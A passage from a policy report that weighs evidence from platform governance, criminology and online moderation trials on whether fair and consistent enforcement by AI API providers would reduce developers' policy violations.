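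Misconduct may also lead a platform to tighten its controls, which would limit how far the misconduct spreads. In *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) used 37 interviews with managers of digital labour platforms to examine whether workers unintentionally strengthen the automated systems they are trying to resist.

### Facebook's treatment of app developers

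The closest precedent for API developers is a US government case against Facebook. For years, Facebook let outside developers' apps collect data about its users and their friends through an API. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Facebook to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. The *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), which the Department of Justice filed on the FTC's behalf, alleges that Facebook violated that order.

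Facebook's platform had more than 36 million apps in 2012. According to the complaint, Facebook generally did not screen developers before giving them access to data. Developers ticked a box to accept its rules, which included a ban on passing users' data to advertising networks or data brokers. An automated tool checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not check whether the policy complied with its rules. Users' protection therefore depended mainly on what Facebook did after it learned of a violation.

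The Department of Justice alleged that Facebook's enforcement against rule-breaking developers was "inadequate" and that the "financial benefit" a developer brought to the company influenced it. Facebook considered a developer's value to the company, for example through a commercial partnership, when deciding how severe a penalty to impose and how quickly to impose it.

According to the complaint, money also affected Facebook's decisions about which developers could have data. In 2013 Facebook considered basing developers' access on whether they spent at least $250,000 on mobile advertising with it. It would have asked those who did to confirm that they needed the data, and it would have cut off the rest. In April 2015 Facebook ended general access to data about users' friends, as it had publicly promised. But it privately let more than two dozen developers keep that access, in some cases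 until 2018.

Facebook settled the case, so the allegations were never tested at trial. The FTC (2019) announced a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue. The settlement also covered much more than uneven enforcement, including claims that Facebook had misled users about privacy settings and facial recognition. The government objected to the favouritism because it left users' data poorly protected, not because it was unfair to smaller developers.

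The government could draw on internal documents about how Facebook made its decisions, a kind of evidence the Amazon study largely lacks. But the complaint does not show whether the favouritism made developers less willing to follow the rules. Most of them probably did not know about it, since Facebook arranged the exemptions privately and did not even tell the independent assessor of its privacy programme that its penalties depended on developers' financial value.

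Hidden favouritism should not spread misconduct in the way that Gawer and Harracá describe, because other developers cannot react to something they have not noticed. It could still increase misuse by the favoured developers if they realised they were unlikely to lose access. Nobody could measure this in Facebook's case, because the company had not kept adequate records of what data developers took or how they used it.

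AI providers have a similar financial incentive, since they lose revenue when they suspend a large API customer. But apparent favouritism may be an exception that the customer negotiated openly with the provider.

In a separate suit, the FTC alleged that Facebook let developers use important APIs only if they agreed not to build competing features or promote other social networks, and that it enforced these conditions by cutting off access. Developers who use AI APIs may similarly suspect that bans on training rival models are meant to limit competition. If they think a provider enforces its rules to protect its own business, they may take its safety rules less seriously too, although the suit did not address that question.

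### Google's pressure on app makers

There is good evidence that platforms influence the businesses that depend on them. Without that influence, uneven enforcement would matter little. McRae (2025) studied a rule change in Google's Play Store, the main source of apps for Android phones, in *Vertical Governance of Online Speech*. On July 27, 2022, Google tightened its rules on violent content and "sensitive events" such as civil unrest and public health emergencies. To stay in the store, a social network had to police its users' posts adequately, much as an API developer has to police what its customers do with a model.

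McRae compared three social networks that presented themselves as havens of free speech. Gettr was already in Google's app store and could be removed. Truth Social, Donald Trump's network, was applying to join. Google had removed Gab in 2017, and Gab did not want to return, so the new rule gave it no reason to change.

The data covered 28 million posts by 62,000 users, which McRae ran through software that rates how threatening a text is on a scale from 0 to 1. The analysis used a triple-differences design, which in simplified form calculates

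effect = (H − L) on Gettr or Truth Social − (H − L) on Gab

where H is the change in the average threat score of users who had posted a lot of threatening content before the new rule, and L is the change for users who had posted little. Subtracting L removes any change that affected everybody on a network. Subtracting the result for Gab removes changes that affected threatening users everywhere, such as a shift in the political mood. McRae's actual model uses each user's earlier threat level rather than two groups.

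Relative to Gab, a user's threat score fell by 44% of the network's earlier average on Gettr and 26% on Truth Social for each standard deviation by which the user's earlier posts were more threatening than average. The combined estimate was 32%. The paper's introduction gives a higher range of 40% to 60%, which these main estimates do not support. The decline began within a week of Google's announcement and lasted until the end of 2024.

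McRae argues that the decline happened because the networks moderated more, not simply because users censored themselves. McRae found no media coverage of Google's change, so few users would have known about it. Brazilian users of Gettr showed almost the same decline as Americans, which makes American political events an unlikely cause. McRae could analyse only posts that remained visible, so the results are mainly evidence of a change in the app makers' conduct, rather than in their users' willingness to make threats.

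The main weakness is that only two networks faced the new rule and only one served as a comparison. Something else could have changed at both Gettr and Truth Social in the same week, although that would be quite a coincidence. Neither network changed its published moderation rules, so the inference that they moderated more strictly depends on the timing of the decline and its concentration among the most threatening users.

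McRae found little sign of displacement. Among 2,555 people who used both Gettr and Gab, those who had been more threatening on Gettr did not become more threatening on Gab after the change. McRae suggests that Google avoided a backlash by acting quietly, whereas earlier research found that removing whole apps drove users to more extreme sites. However, many people left Gettr in the following months, and the most threatening of them had become especially likely to mention moderation before they left. Some may have gone to sites that McRae did not track.

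The networks may also have gone further than they needed to. Users who had often discussed election fraud or the January 6 attack on the US Capitol posted less about these topics after the change, even though most such posts were lawful. Lando's argument about people who take extra care to avoid punishment predicts this response.

McRae did not study uneven enforcement, but Google's treatment of the three networks suggests when the threat of exclusion works. The threat seems to have changed Gettr, which risked losing its place in Google's app store, and Truth Social, which wanted to be admitted. Google rejected Truth Social's app in August 2022, citing posts that incited violence, and accepted it in October on condition that the network remove such posts. Gab, which Google had banned five years earlier, relied on its website and continued to resist moderation. A ban may therefore end a platform's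 influence over a business unless the business wants to return and has a realistic way to do so.

### How far the comparison with API developers holds

Sellers on Amazon can see a lot of what their rivals do, because listings, prices and reviews are public and a seller who suspects that a product is counterfeit can buy one to check. API developers can examine a rival's product but not the requests it sends to the model, so they will usually notice a violation only if it is visible in the product. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic require a qualified professional to take part when a product gives medical advice. If a health app ignores this rule, any competitor can find out by signing up. But if the app's owner secretly trains a rival model on Claude's answers, competitors will probably never know.

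Even when API developers see a rival violate a usage policy, they may not know which provider's model the rival uses or whether the provider has already sent a warning. They are more likely to see forum posts from people who say a provider suspended them for no reason. Such posts could damage trust in the provider, but they do not show developers profiting from violations, which is essential to the Amazon process.

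Competition among API developers is also less direct. Two Amazon sellers may offer nearly identical phone cases on the same page of search results, while a tutoring service and a contract-drafting tool do not compete for customers, even if both use the same model. The comparison with Amazon works better in crowded markets, such as those for writing tools, coding assistants and companion chatbots. Even there, customers do not usually find products through a ranking the AI provider controls, so developers have no equivalent of the fake reviews that push a product up Amazon's results.

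Developers can still lose sales to a rival that breaks the rules to cut costs. Suppose two companies each sell a writing tool for $20 a month and pay an AI provider $8 per subscriber, leaving $12. One starts buying access from an unauthorised reseller for $3 and lowers its price to $16. It now keeps $13 per subscriber and attracts new customers. If the honest company matches the price, it keeps only $8. These figures are invented, but they show how a violation that customers never see could put a competitor under the kind of pressure Amazon sellers describe.

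This pressure applies mostly to commercial and access rules. A criminal who sells a phishing tool takes no customers from an honest writing tool, so the writing tool's owner doesn't need to break the same rule to compete. Rules against harm come under similar pressure only when ordinary customers want what the rules prohibit, as some might want medical advice without paying for a professional's involvement. The Amazon study is therefore a reason to expect more unauthorised resale and more corner-cutting in consumer products, but little reason to expect more cyberattacks or weapons work.

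API developers also have fewer ways to attack each other than Amazon sellers do. Because providers hold developers responsible for their users, a company could pose as a rival's customer and send prohibited requests to try to get the rival suspended. That risk is hypothetical, whereas Amazon sellers complained of actual hijackings.

Leaving is usually easier for API developers. Amazon sellers who leave lose access to the marketplace's customers. Facebook's app developers had even less choice, because no other company could supply the same data about Facebook users and their friends. An API developer normally has its own customers and uses the model as one part of its product, so it can switch to another provider or run a model whose weights anyone can download. It may have to rewrite and retest its product, and the new model may be worse. But a developer who has lost faith in a provider can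 often leave instead of cheating, which should make the final step of the Amazon process less common. Easy switching also weakens the threat of suspension. The networks McRae studied had fewer alternatives, because Google and Apple run the only official app stores for their phones, and Android phones made up about 42% of the US market.

The developers most likely to behave like Amazon's sellers are small companies that compete in crowded consumer markets and have built their product around one model they cannot easily replace. They can inspect their rivals' products, they lose money when those rivals break the provider's rules, and they are unlikely to have a contact at the provider who can explain why it has not acted.

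## Evidence from criminology on fair treatment and reoffending

Some Amazon sellers blamed their rule-breaking on unfair treatment, but interviews cannot show whether unfair treatment caused it. Criminologists have studied the same question with stronger methods. They have followed offenders for years, checked their statements against police records and, in some trials, randomly assigned people to fairer treatment. Most of the people they studied were drivers or city residents, but a smaller group of studies covers taxpayers and businesses, which are more like API developers.

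### Does fairness cause compliance?

People who think the police are fair tend to report breaking fewer laws. Nix (2021), in *Procedural Justice in Policing*, reviews surveys that found this in the United States, Slovenia and elsewhere. People who see the police as fair also tend to see them as legitimate, and people who see them as legitimate tend to report committing fewer offences.

The Slovenian survey shows why this is weak evidence of cause and effect. In it, 683 young adults gave their opinion of the police and reported how often they had committed six petty offences in the previous six months. The offences came before they gave their opinions, so getting into trouble may have lowered some people's opinion of the police.

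In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) update their 2017 argument that nobody has shown that treating people more fairly makes them obey the law more. Nix gives two other possible explanations for the correlation between perceived fairness and compliance. People with strong ties to family and work may be more law-abiding and also think better of the police, or the police may be less fair to people who don't cooperate. When Nix and colleagues gave officers a written account of a traffic stop or similar encounter, those who read about a disrespectful, uncooperative citizen thought it less important to treat that person fairly.

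Both explanations could apply to API developers. A company with a compliance department will probably break fewer rules and get better answers from its provider. A developer who ignores three warnings will probably get a curt suspension notice and complain about it.

Nagin and Telep's main objection is that people form their views of the police over a lifetime, from their families, communities and history, so one polite encounter is unlikely to change much. They are most sceptical that fair treatment reduces violence and theft, because almost everybody already accepts the laws against them. The first point is weaker for AI providers, because developers did not grow up with opinions of them, and a warning email may be most of what a developer knows about a provider's enforcement. The second point applies well to AI providers, and is another reason to expect fairness to matter most for commercial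 and access rules.

Tyler, who proposed the theory, accepted that experiments on policing were scarce but argued that experiments in other settings justified going ahead with reform. Vaughn, Feigenberg and Luben (2021) make a similar case in *Procedural Justice Training for Police*. They point to consistent results from workplaces and courts, and call the idea that policing is a unique kind of authority "speculative". If they are right, the theory might extend to AI providers. But they acknowledge that studies of police training have had mixed results.

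The two sides therefore disagreed less about the evidence than about whether policymakers should wait for more. Later research has not settled the matter in Tyler's favour. According to Nix, a meta-analysis of dozens of studies found that perceived fairness was only weakly linked to compliance, and that the link was hard to establish in studies that followed the same people over time.

### Trials that assigned fairer treatment at random

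The Canberra trial, in Australia, followed offenders for four years. Between July 1995 and December 1997, police caught 900 people driving over the alcohol limit, and researchers randomly assigned each to court or to a restorative justice conference. Going to court nearly always meant a conviction, a fine, a suspended licence and being named in the local newspaper. At a conference, the driver discussed the offence with friends or relatives, a police officer and usually a member of the community, then agreed to make amends, for example by donating to charity. Drivers who took part as required had their charges dropped.

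*Reintegrative Shaming, Procedural Justice, and Recidivism* (2007) measured drivers' attitudes and offending. Drivers rated conferences as fairer than court, and two years later those who had attended one saw the law as more legitimate than those who had gone to court. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often the police caught them drink-driving again. Overall, 10% of drivers reoffended in the first two years and 8% in the next two.

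The trial could have missed a modest benefit. If each group had about 450 drivers, chance alone could easily produce a gap of three percentage points, so the trial would probably not have detected a fall from 10% to 7%. The paper's explanation is that the conferences were weak, because drink-driving rarely has a victim for the offender to face and some officers led the meetings badly. Two effects may also have cancelled out. Conferences were fairer than court, which may have made drivers more willing to obey the law, but they were also more lenient, which may have made drivers less afraid of breaking it.

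The paper also compares drivers by their beliefs instead of by where they were sent. How fair a driver had found the process predicted how legitimate they considered the law two years later, which in turn predicted arrests in the third and fourth years. Perceived fairness did not directly predict reoffending. Among drivers who saw the law as most legitimate, 3.3% reoffended, compared with 15.6% of those who saw it as least legitimate.

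This second comparison is not randomised, so Nagin and Telep's objections apply to it. Drivers may have thought less of the law because they were still drinking and driving. The measures also overlap, because the paper's index of procedural justice included drivers' views of the law's legitimacy at the first interview. Part of the result may be that people who respected the law at the start still respected it two years later.

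An AI provider that replaced its form letters with proper hearings could therefore expect developers to think better of it, but the Canberra trial gives little reason to believe they would violate its policies less often.

The most recent trial tested something closer to a better suspension notice. *Enhancing Procedural Justness of Encounters Through Substantiation (EPJETS)* (Sahin, Caplan and colleagues, 2025), a summary made available by the US Department of Justice, describes an experiment in Atlantic County, New Jersey. Between November 2022 and June 2024, police stopped 1,423 drivers, mostly for speeding, and drew a card from a shuffled stack to decide how to treat each one. Some drivers got an ordinary stop. With the others, the officer had a respectful two-way conversation, used crash statistics and maps to explain why police were enforcing the limit there, and offered a code for watching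 the body-camera footage online.

Right after the stop, 782 drivers answered survey questions on a five-point scale. Trust in the police averaged 4.62 among drivers who got the new treatment and 4.47 among the rest. The averages for feeling obliged to obey were 4.43 and 4.31. Sahin and colleagues write that their protocol improves compliance with police directives, but they measured only attitudes and did not check whether the drivers sped again.

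Drivers in the survey had also just met the officer, who introduced the researcher to them. Most would have answered before the footage was online, so the trial mainly tested the effect of offering footage rather than of watching it. By analogy, a provider that explained a warning and offered the relevant logs might lead developers to view it slightly more favourably, at least on the day of the warning.

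Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, measured both attitudes and crime, and found less crime on streets patrolled by officers trained in procedural justice. They randomly assigned half of 120 high-crime residential streets in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston to officers with 40 hours of this training. Officers without it patrolled the other half. The study involved 28 officers, and the patrols lasted nine months in each city.

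Observers who rode along with the officers, without knowing which ones had done the training, found the trained officers more respectful and more willing to listen. Trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests, and recorded crime on their streets was 14% lower than on the comparison streets. After the patrols ended, the gap was 10% and no longer statistically significant.

Tyler's theory does not easily explain the fall in crime, because residents did not rate the police as fairer or more legitimate. However, they became less likely than residents of the comparison streets to say that officers harassed people or used too much force. Weisburd and colleagues suggest that perceived legitimacy may not have changed because untrained officers still answered emergency calls on the same streets.

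The fall may also partly reflect how police record crime. An incident enters the statistics only if an officer writes a report, and officers who make far fewer arrests may write fewer reports. Residents' calls about crime, which do not depend on those reports, fell by a statistically insignificant 9%. However, recorded crime fell by more than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests in either group.

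The trial measured crime on whole streets, not whether the people those officers dealt with reoffended. A provider running the equivalent test would compare violations across two large groups of developers, including many it had never sanctioned.

These trials fit a wider pattern: fair treatment reliably improves how people feel about an encounter, but its other effects are less certain. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* cites a systematic review of 28 studies of police interventions. People whom the police treated in line with procedural justice theory had about 1.5 times the odds of reporting fair treatment and 1.6 times the odds of complying and cooperating. The review found no significant effect on legitimacy.

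### Certainty and severity of punishment

A provider could instead try to deter violations by making punishment more likely or harsher. Research on deterrence, including NSI's paper, generally supports making punishment more likely rather than harsher.

Likelihood has two parts, the chance of detection and the chance of punishment after detection. The expected cost of a violation is then

expected cost = D × P × S

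where D is the chance that the provider detects the violation, P is the chance that it then imposes a penalty, and S is again the developer's loss. If D is 20%, P is 50% and S is $50,000, the expected cost is $5,000. Doubling any of the three raises it to $10,000, so a developer who reasoned this way would not care which one the provider changed.

Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed 410 chief executives, mostly of small organisations, about Australia's nursing-home regulations and compared their beliefs with official compliance records. They found some evidence that executives who expected inspectors to detect violations ran more compliant homes, but beliefs about the likelihood and severity of punishment made no difference. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, tested the model again with data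 from repeated inspections and found partial confirmation that expecting detection went with better compliance.

If API developers behave the same way, a provider would do better to detect more violations and respond mildly than to miss most of them and ban a few developers as an example. This applies best to careless developers and competitive businesses, since detecting a criminal achieves little unless the criminal also loses access.

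### Regulated firms and taxpayers

Scholz left open whether procedural justice theory extends to corporations. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, tested this on the same nursing homes by asking whether homes improved more between inspections if their directors thought the inspection process was fair. Inspectors visited most of the homes twice, 18 to 20 months apart. Each time, a team rated the home against 31 standards covering matters such as health care, privacy and safety, discussed the ratings with staff, and then wrote a final report, to which the home could object.

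They divided fairness into six parts. The last column of the table gives possible equivalents for an API developer.

| Part of fairness | Meaning for a nursing home | Possible equivalent for an API developer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Inspectors treat different homes alike | Rivals who do the same thing get the same penalty |
| Accuracy | The ratings are correct | The provider correctly identifies what the developer did |
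| Correctability | The home can get a mistake put right | An appeal can restore a wrongly suspended account |
| Control | The director has a say and some influence on the result | The provider considers the developer's explanation before deciding |
| Impartiality | No bias based on race, sex, nationality or similar traits | No bias based on the developer's nationality |
| Ethicality | Inspectors respect the director's rights | The provider honours its contract |

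Only control predicted improvement. Compliance improved more in homes whose directors thought that inspectors had listened to them and that what they said had influenced the ratings. Control resembles what Tyler calls voice. Nix reports a similar result from 2,671 police encounters in Cincinnati, where people were less likely to disobey an officer who let them give their side.

Consistency, the part of fair treatment closest to this report's subject, did not predict improvement. Universal satisfaction does not explain this, since about a third of directors disagreed that inspection teams were consistent. Inconsistency may matter less to nursing homes than to Amazon sellers, because directors usually don't see other homes being inspected, and a home does not lose residents overnight when a competitor gets a generous rating. API developers fall somewhere in between, since they rarely see how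 a provider treats their rivals but may lose customers to rivals who break the rules.

The finding about control is fairly tentative. Makkai and Braithwaite asked directors about fairness after the second inspection, when a director who had just received a good report would be more inclined to say that inspectors had listened. Testing six parts of fairness also raises the odds that one will appear to matter by chance, and the study did not randomly assign homes to inspectors who listened. But it measured compliance through independent inspections, which most research on perceived fairness lacks.

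It also found that directors' satisfaction with the regulator depended more on fairness than on the ratings they received. A provider that improved its appeals process and then surveyed developers might therefore find them much happier and mistake that for better compliance.

Resentment can also affect people outside the dispute. The head of an American nursing-home trade association told the researchers that a manager who considered a fine unfair would spite the regulators by "cutting the meat and eggs expenditure". This is one person's claim, from an industry with an interest in avoiding fines. An API developer might similarly recover the cost of a suspension by spending less on monitoring its own users, which could increase misuse even if nobody at the company intended it.

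Regulators' trust in those they regulate may also improve compliance. Braithwaite (1994), in *Trust and Compliance*, found that compliance improved more in nursing homes that inspectors trusted. But inspectors also intervened more in homes they considered untrustworthy, so some of the trusted homes may already have been better run.

In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues asked business professionals how they would respond to hypothetical situations whose details varied. Fairness and legitimacy mattered only when managers had direct contact with the authorities. Most API developers deal with automated emails and web forms, so a provider's fairness may influence them less than inspectors' fairness influenced nursing homes. It should matter more to large customers who have a contact at the provider, although these customers are also the least likely to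 receive a form letter.

Murphy, Bradford and Jackson (2016), in *Motivating compliance behavior among offenders*, surveyed 359 tax offenders three times. Those who felt fairly treated were more likely to comply, partly because they saw the authority as legitimate and, to a slightly greater extent, because they felt they belonged to the community it represents. Offenders who saw a greater risk of penalties complied slightly less.

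Following the same people over time makes it less likely that cause and effect are reversed, but other differences between offenders could still explain the result. The evidence also comes from surveys, and tax offenders have reasons to give respectable answers. Social identity is probably weaker among API developers than among taxpayers, who usually belong to the country that collects the tax. A developer is a provider's customer and may also be using its competitors.

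Researchers disagree about whether identity is the link. Posch's thesis, based on a trial in Scotland and several online experiments, found that the link was people's personal sense of power. This sense of power is closer to the control that mattered in the nursing homes. A provider can offer control even to developers who feel no attachment to the company, for example by letting them explain flagged requests before a suspension takes effect.

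### Graduated sanctions

If some firms respond to a conversation and others only to a threat, a regulator that treats them all the same way will be too harsh on some and too soft on others. As a solution, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* proposed a pyramid of enforcement. Regulators handle most cases at the wide base, where they persuade and advise. The higher levels are warnings, fines, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the tip, its permanent loss. The regulator moves up when a firm refuses to cooperate and back down when the firm puts things right.

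Each level depends on those above it. A firm takes advice seriously because it knows the regulator can go further. By the time the regulator does, the firm has had several chances to explain itself and comply, so a severe penalty should seem fairer than it would have at the start. Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite returned to the pyramid in *Regulating aged care* (2007), a later book on nursing homes.

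Google's published enforcement steps look much like the pyramid Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, but they start with an email rather than a conversation. If a developer cannot reply to a warning, the provider cannot easily tell whether the developer is careless, confused or dishonest, which it needs to know to choose the next step.

The evidence is stronger for parts of this approach than for the whole. Scholz's workplace-safety findings support flexibility, and the nursing-home studies suggest that detecting violations and listening to managers both help. None of these studies randomly assigned some firms to escalating penalties and others to immediate ones.

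Graduated sanctions also make enforcement look uneven. Suppose two developers resell API access without permission. One replies to the provider's warning and stops within a day, while the other ignores three warnings and loses its account. The provider has applied the same policy to both, but the second developer can truthfully post that it lost its account for reselling access while a rival that did the same kept its own. To prevent that misunderstanding, the provider would have to publish its escalation rules and list the earlier warnings in the suspension notice.

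An enforcement pyramid works only if the regulator can recognise a firm it has dealt with before. A nursing home has an address and a licence, but a banned developer can return under a new name and start again at the lowest step. If every new account gets one warning before a suspension, a fraudster with ten accounts gets ten warnings. A provider can limit this by skipping the lower steps for serious violations of harm rules, and by checking whether a new account belongs to someone it has banned. Stricter checks would catch more fraudsters, but they would also link more innocent developers to other people's bans.

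## Surveys and experiments with users sanctioned by online platforms

Social media companies, like AI providers, sanction users mostly through automated checks and standard notices. They also record who breaks the rules again, so researchers can check whether users who felt fairly treated or received a better explanation were less likely to do so. Hardly anyone has studied how users react to learning that others got a lighter penalty for the same conduct.

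### Perceived fairness and recidivism on Twitter

The closest evidence on that question comes from *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022), a survey of people in mainly English-speaking countries who had recently broken Twitter's rules on hateful conduct, abuse or the promotion of self-harm. Twitter had made each of them delete a tweet before they could use the site again. Of the 186,405 who saw the invitation, 10,487 started the survey and 6,385 finished it. The researchers matched the answers with Twitter's records of each person's violations in the six months before the survey and the 90 days after it.

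Of the respondents, 22% broke a rule again within those 90 days. People who thought the process was fair were slightly less likely to do so. Katsaros and colleagues give a standardized beta of −0.05 in their text and −0.07 in their diagram of the model. One standard deviation in perceived fairness was about one point on the survey's five-point scale, so a user who rated the process one point fairer was two to three percentage points less likely to reoffend.

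The full model, which included how fair users found the process, their earlier violations and whether they agreed with the decision, explained only 3% of the variation in recidivism. Twitter would therefore learn very little about which users would reoffend by asking them how fair the process was. Users' records were more useful, since each earlier violation was associated with a rise in recidivism of about four percentage points.

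Even a weak link between perceived fairness and recidivism can matter on a large platform. If a one-point increase in perceived fairness caused a two-percentage-point drop in recidivism, there would be 2,000 fewer repeat offenders per 100,000 sanctions. But rewording a notice is unlikely to raise perceived fairness by a full point. In the Atlantic County traffic trial, more respectful stops raised drivers' trust in the police by only 0.15 points.

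One survey question was about uneven enforcement, specifically whether Twitter treated everyone the same when it told people to remove tweets. Respondents mostly disagreed, with an average score of 1.9 out of 5. Agreement had a correlation of −0.07 with recidivism, which means the two shared about 0.5% of their variation. The correlations for feeling respected (−0.09) and for having received a clear explanation (−0.06) were similar, and chance could account for the differences. Belief in equal treatment therefore predicted recidivism about as weakly as other aspects of fairness did. In the Australian nursing homes, by contrast, believing that inspectors were consistent did not predict compliance at all.

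The item measured what users believed, and few of them can have known how Twitter handled other people's violations. Some may just have been annoyed. When asked why they had posted the tweet, 12.8% said they had seen other people posting similar things. They may have copied other people's misconduct, or they may have honestly misjudged what Twitter allowed. About a third thought the tweet was appropriate, and a quarter believed that Twitter had no rules or weren't sure whether it did, although it had just enforced one against them.

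### Who is missing from the Twitter results

Only 5.6% of the people who saw the invitation started the survey, which could bias the results in either direction. The survey understates the link between fairness and recidivism if users who felt mistreated and later reoffended mostly ignored the invitation, and overstates it if those users were especially keen to complain. Comparing respondents' recidivism with that of the 175,918 people who ignored the invitation would show how unusual the respondents were.

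A further 49,221 eligible users never saw the invitation because they had not logged in, had left Twitter, or had lost their accounts for further or more serious violations. The survey therefore missed many of the people most likely to have reacted badly to a sanction. A respondent who later quit in anger, or opened a new account to carry on as before, would have counted as compliant because the old account had no more violations. Both problems could hide harm caused by unfair treatment.

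Uneven enforcement could have produced the correlation by itself. Twitter's records include only the violations it detected. If it watched some users more closely than others, those users would have had more recorded violations and more reason to feel singled out, even if they behaved no worse than anyone else.

The survey measured perceived fairness before the repeat violations occurred, which is better than asking about both at once, but Nagin and Telep's doubts about cause and effect still apply. Twitter paid for much of the study, and two of its four authors were advising the company under contract.

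### What explanations do

Three of the four researchers had already studied Facebook users. The Social Media Governance Initiative (SMGI) at Yale Law School, which Katsaros directs, summarises their findings in *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, a guide for platform staff. The researchers first surveyed people whose posts Facebook had removed. Those who felt more fairly treated broke fewer rules afterwards, even after accounting for earlier violations.

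In a later randomised trial, some users received a lesson on Facebook's rules in the week after a removal. They followed the rules slightly more than the other users and submitted fewer appeals. Random assignment makes it reasonable to conclude that the lesson caused the improvement, but it could have worked by making Facebook seem fairer or by teaching careless users what the rules were. The fall in appeals is also ambiguous, since users may have accepted the decision or decided that arguing was pointless.

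In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023), Meta said it would restrict Facebook users less quickly and explain its decisions more, partly because it sometimes made mistakes. Silicon Republic reports Meta's estimate that nearly 80% of users with few strikes do not break the rules again within 60 days. Meta took this as a sign that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation, but the estimate has no comparison group. On Twitter, 78% of respondents did not reoffend within 90 days, although on average they thought the process was unfair.

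Meta let users erase a first strike by taking a short course. According to *Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies*, those who took it became less likely to break the rules. But users who chose to take it were probably more conscientious to begin with.

Reddit's volunteer moderators often remove posts without giving a reason, which makes the site useful for studying explanations. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after a removal. About 40% said they had received an explanation, and they were much more likely than the rest to consider the removal fair (β = 0.38) and slightly more likely to say they would post again. The survey did not measure whether users later broke more rules.

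A separate 2019 study by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert examined later behaviour, using 32 million Reddit posts. According to SMGI, they estimated that explaining every removal could reduce the chance of another removal by 20%. Full comments worked better than short labels, and explanations from bots worked as well as those from people. This is encouraging for AI providers, which would struggle to write every notice by hand. However, moderators chose when to explain, and they may have made more effort for users who seemed likely to improve.

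*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation decisions on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 and found that detailed explanations that worked for routine violations could backfire for serious ones. Users complied more after a bot had moderated them than after a person had, although bots may handle simpler cases. This study was observational too, and only 33 of the 480 language effects it tested remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a notice that works for account sharing will also work for fraud.

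Teaching people the rules can improve compliance even among those who have never been sanctioned. In a 2019 trial across 2,190 discussions on a Reddit science forum, Matias tested the effect of posting the rules where everyone could see them, and Katsaros and colleagues report that new members then complied more. These newcomers had not yet broken a rule, so fair treatment after a violation cannot explain the result.

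*Transparency, Fairness, and Coping* (Ma, Li and Kou, 2023) surveyed 291 players whom online games had punished, for example by restricting their chat or suspending their accounts. Players who received an explanation thought the punishment was fairer. Perceived fairness was a stronger predictor than perceived transparency of how players intended to cope, such as by solving the problem or seeking support. The survey did not check whether they misbehaved again.

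### Field experiments with notices, warnings and suspensions

People are unlikely to learn from a sanction they don't know about. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, 2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments, comparing those that scored just high enough for automatic action with those that fell just short. In shorter threads, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, while hiding one had no clear effect. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) points out that Facebook notified users when it deleted their comments. The notice, the deletion or both could have caused the reduction. An AI provider that blocks suspicious requests without telling the developer may stop individual violations without changing the developer's habits.

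Grüning and Katsaros also ran two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. In the second, software hid offensive posts from half the users, which cut their views of such posts by 95%. These users did not write significantly less offensive content than the other half. If misconduct spread simply because people saw it, they should have written less. But offensive posts on Nextdoor don't earn their writers money, and seeing a rival profit from breaking a rule may have a stronger effect.

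Other experimenters tried warning people before imposing a penalty. *Short of Suspension* reports a Twitter experiment in which randomly chosen followers of suspended users, who had themselves used hateful language, were warned that they might be suspended next. In *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users*, Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi (2025) studied Pigg Party, a Japanese cartoon-avatar chat app. They used a model to identify users at high risk of committing or suffering violations linked to sexual grooming. About 12,800 of these users received a message that explained why they were getting it and repeated the rules, and a similar number got nothing. Violations by women fell for 12 weeks, but the effect on men was limited. The model had rated men as the higher risk, so warnings may work best on people who were less likely to offend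 anyway.

Giving sanctioned users a chance to talk has had less effect. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recruited 893 Reddit users whose toxic comments moderators had removed, and assigned most of them to talk with an AI chatbot. About a fifth of those who talked to it reflected on their behaviour, and a similar share were hostile. Over the next month, they were no less toxic than a control group. This was a weak test of giving users a voice, because the chatbots could not restore a comment. The sample was also probably too small to reveal an effect like the one on Twitter.

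The largest trials, described in *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025), varied the length of suspensions among almost 800,000 users of Roblox, a gaming platform. According to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*, first-time offenders were suspended for an hour or a day, and second-time offenders for one day or three. In both trials, the longer suspension reduced reoffending. The effect faded but lasted at least three weeks, well after the suspensions had ended. The Digital Speaker's *Can You Discipline the Internet Without Losing It?* reports reductions of 6.7% and 8.1%. If 22% of players would otherwise have reoffended, as on Twitter, a 6.7% reduction would be about 1.5 percentage points.

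This result is slightly surprising, because criminologists generally find that harsher punishment adds little deterrence. One possible reason is that some players never notice a one-hour suspension. It doesn't follow that an AI provider should suspend developers for longer, since even a day without service could be expensive for them.

### Unequal treatment is different from poor explanation

Suppose a provider suspends the owner of a writing tool for buying access from an unauthorised reseller. If it also suspends a competitor for doing the same, but sends both companies the same uninformative form letter, a better explanation would help. If it ignores the competitor, a full explanation might make the owner angrier, because the owner would know exactly which rule the competitor was breaking without being punished.

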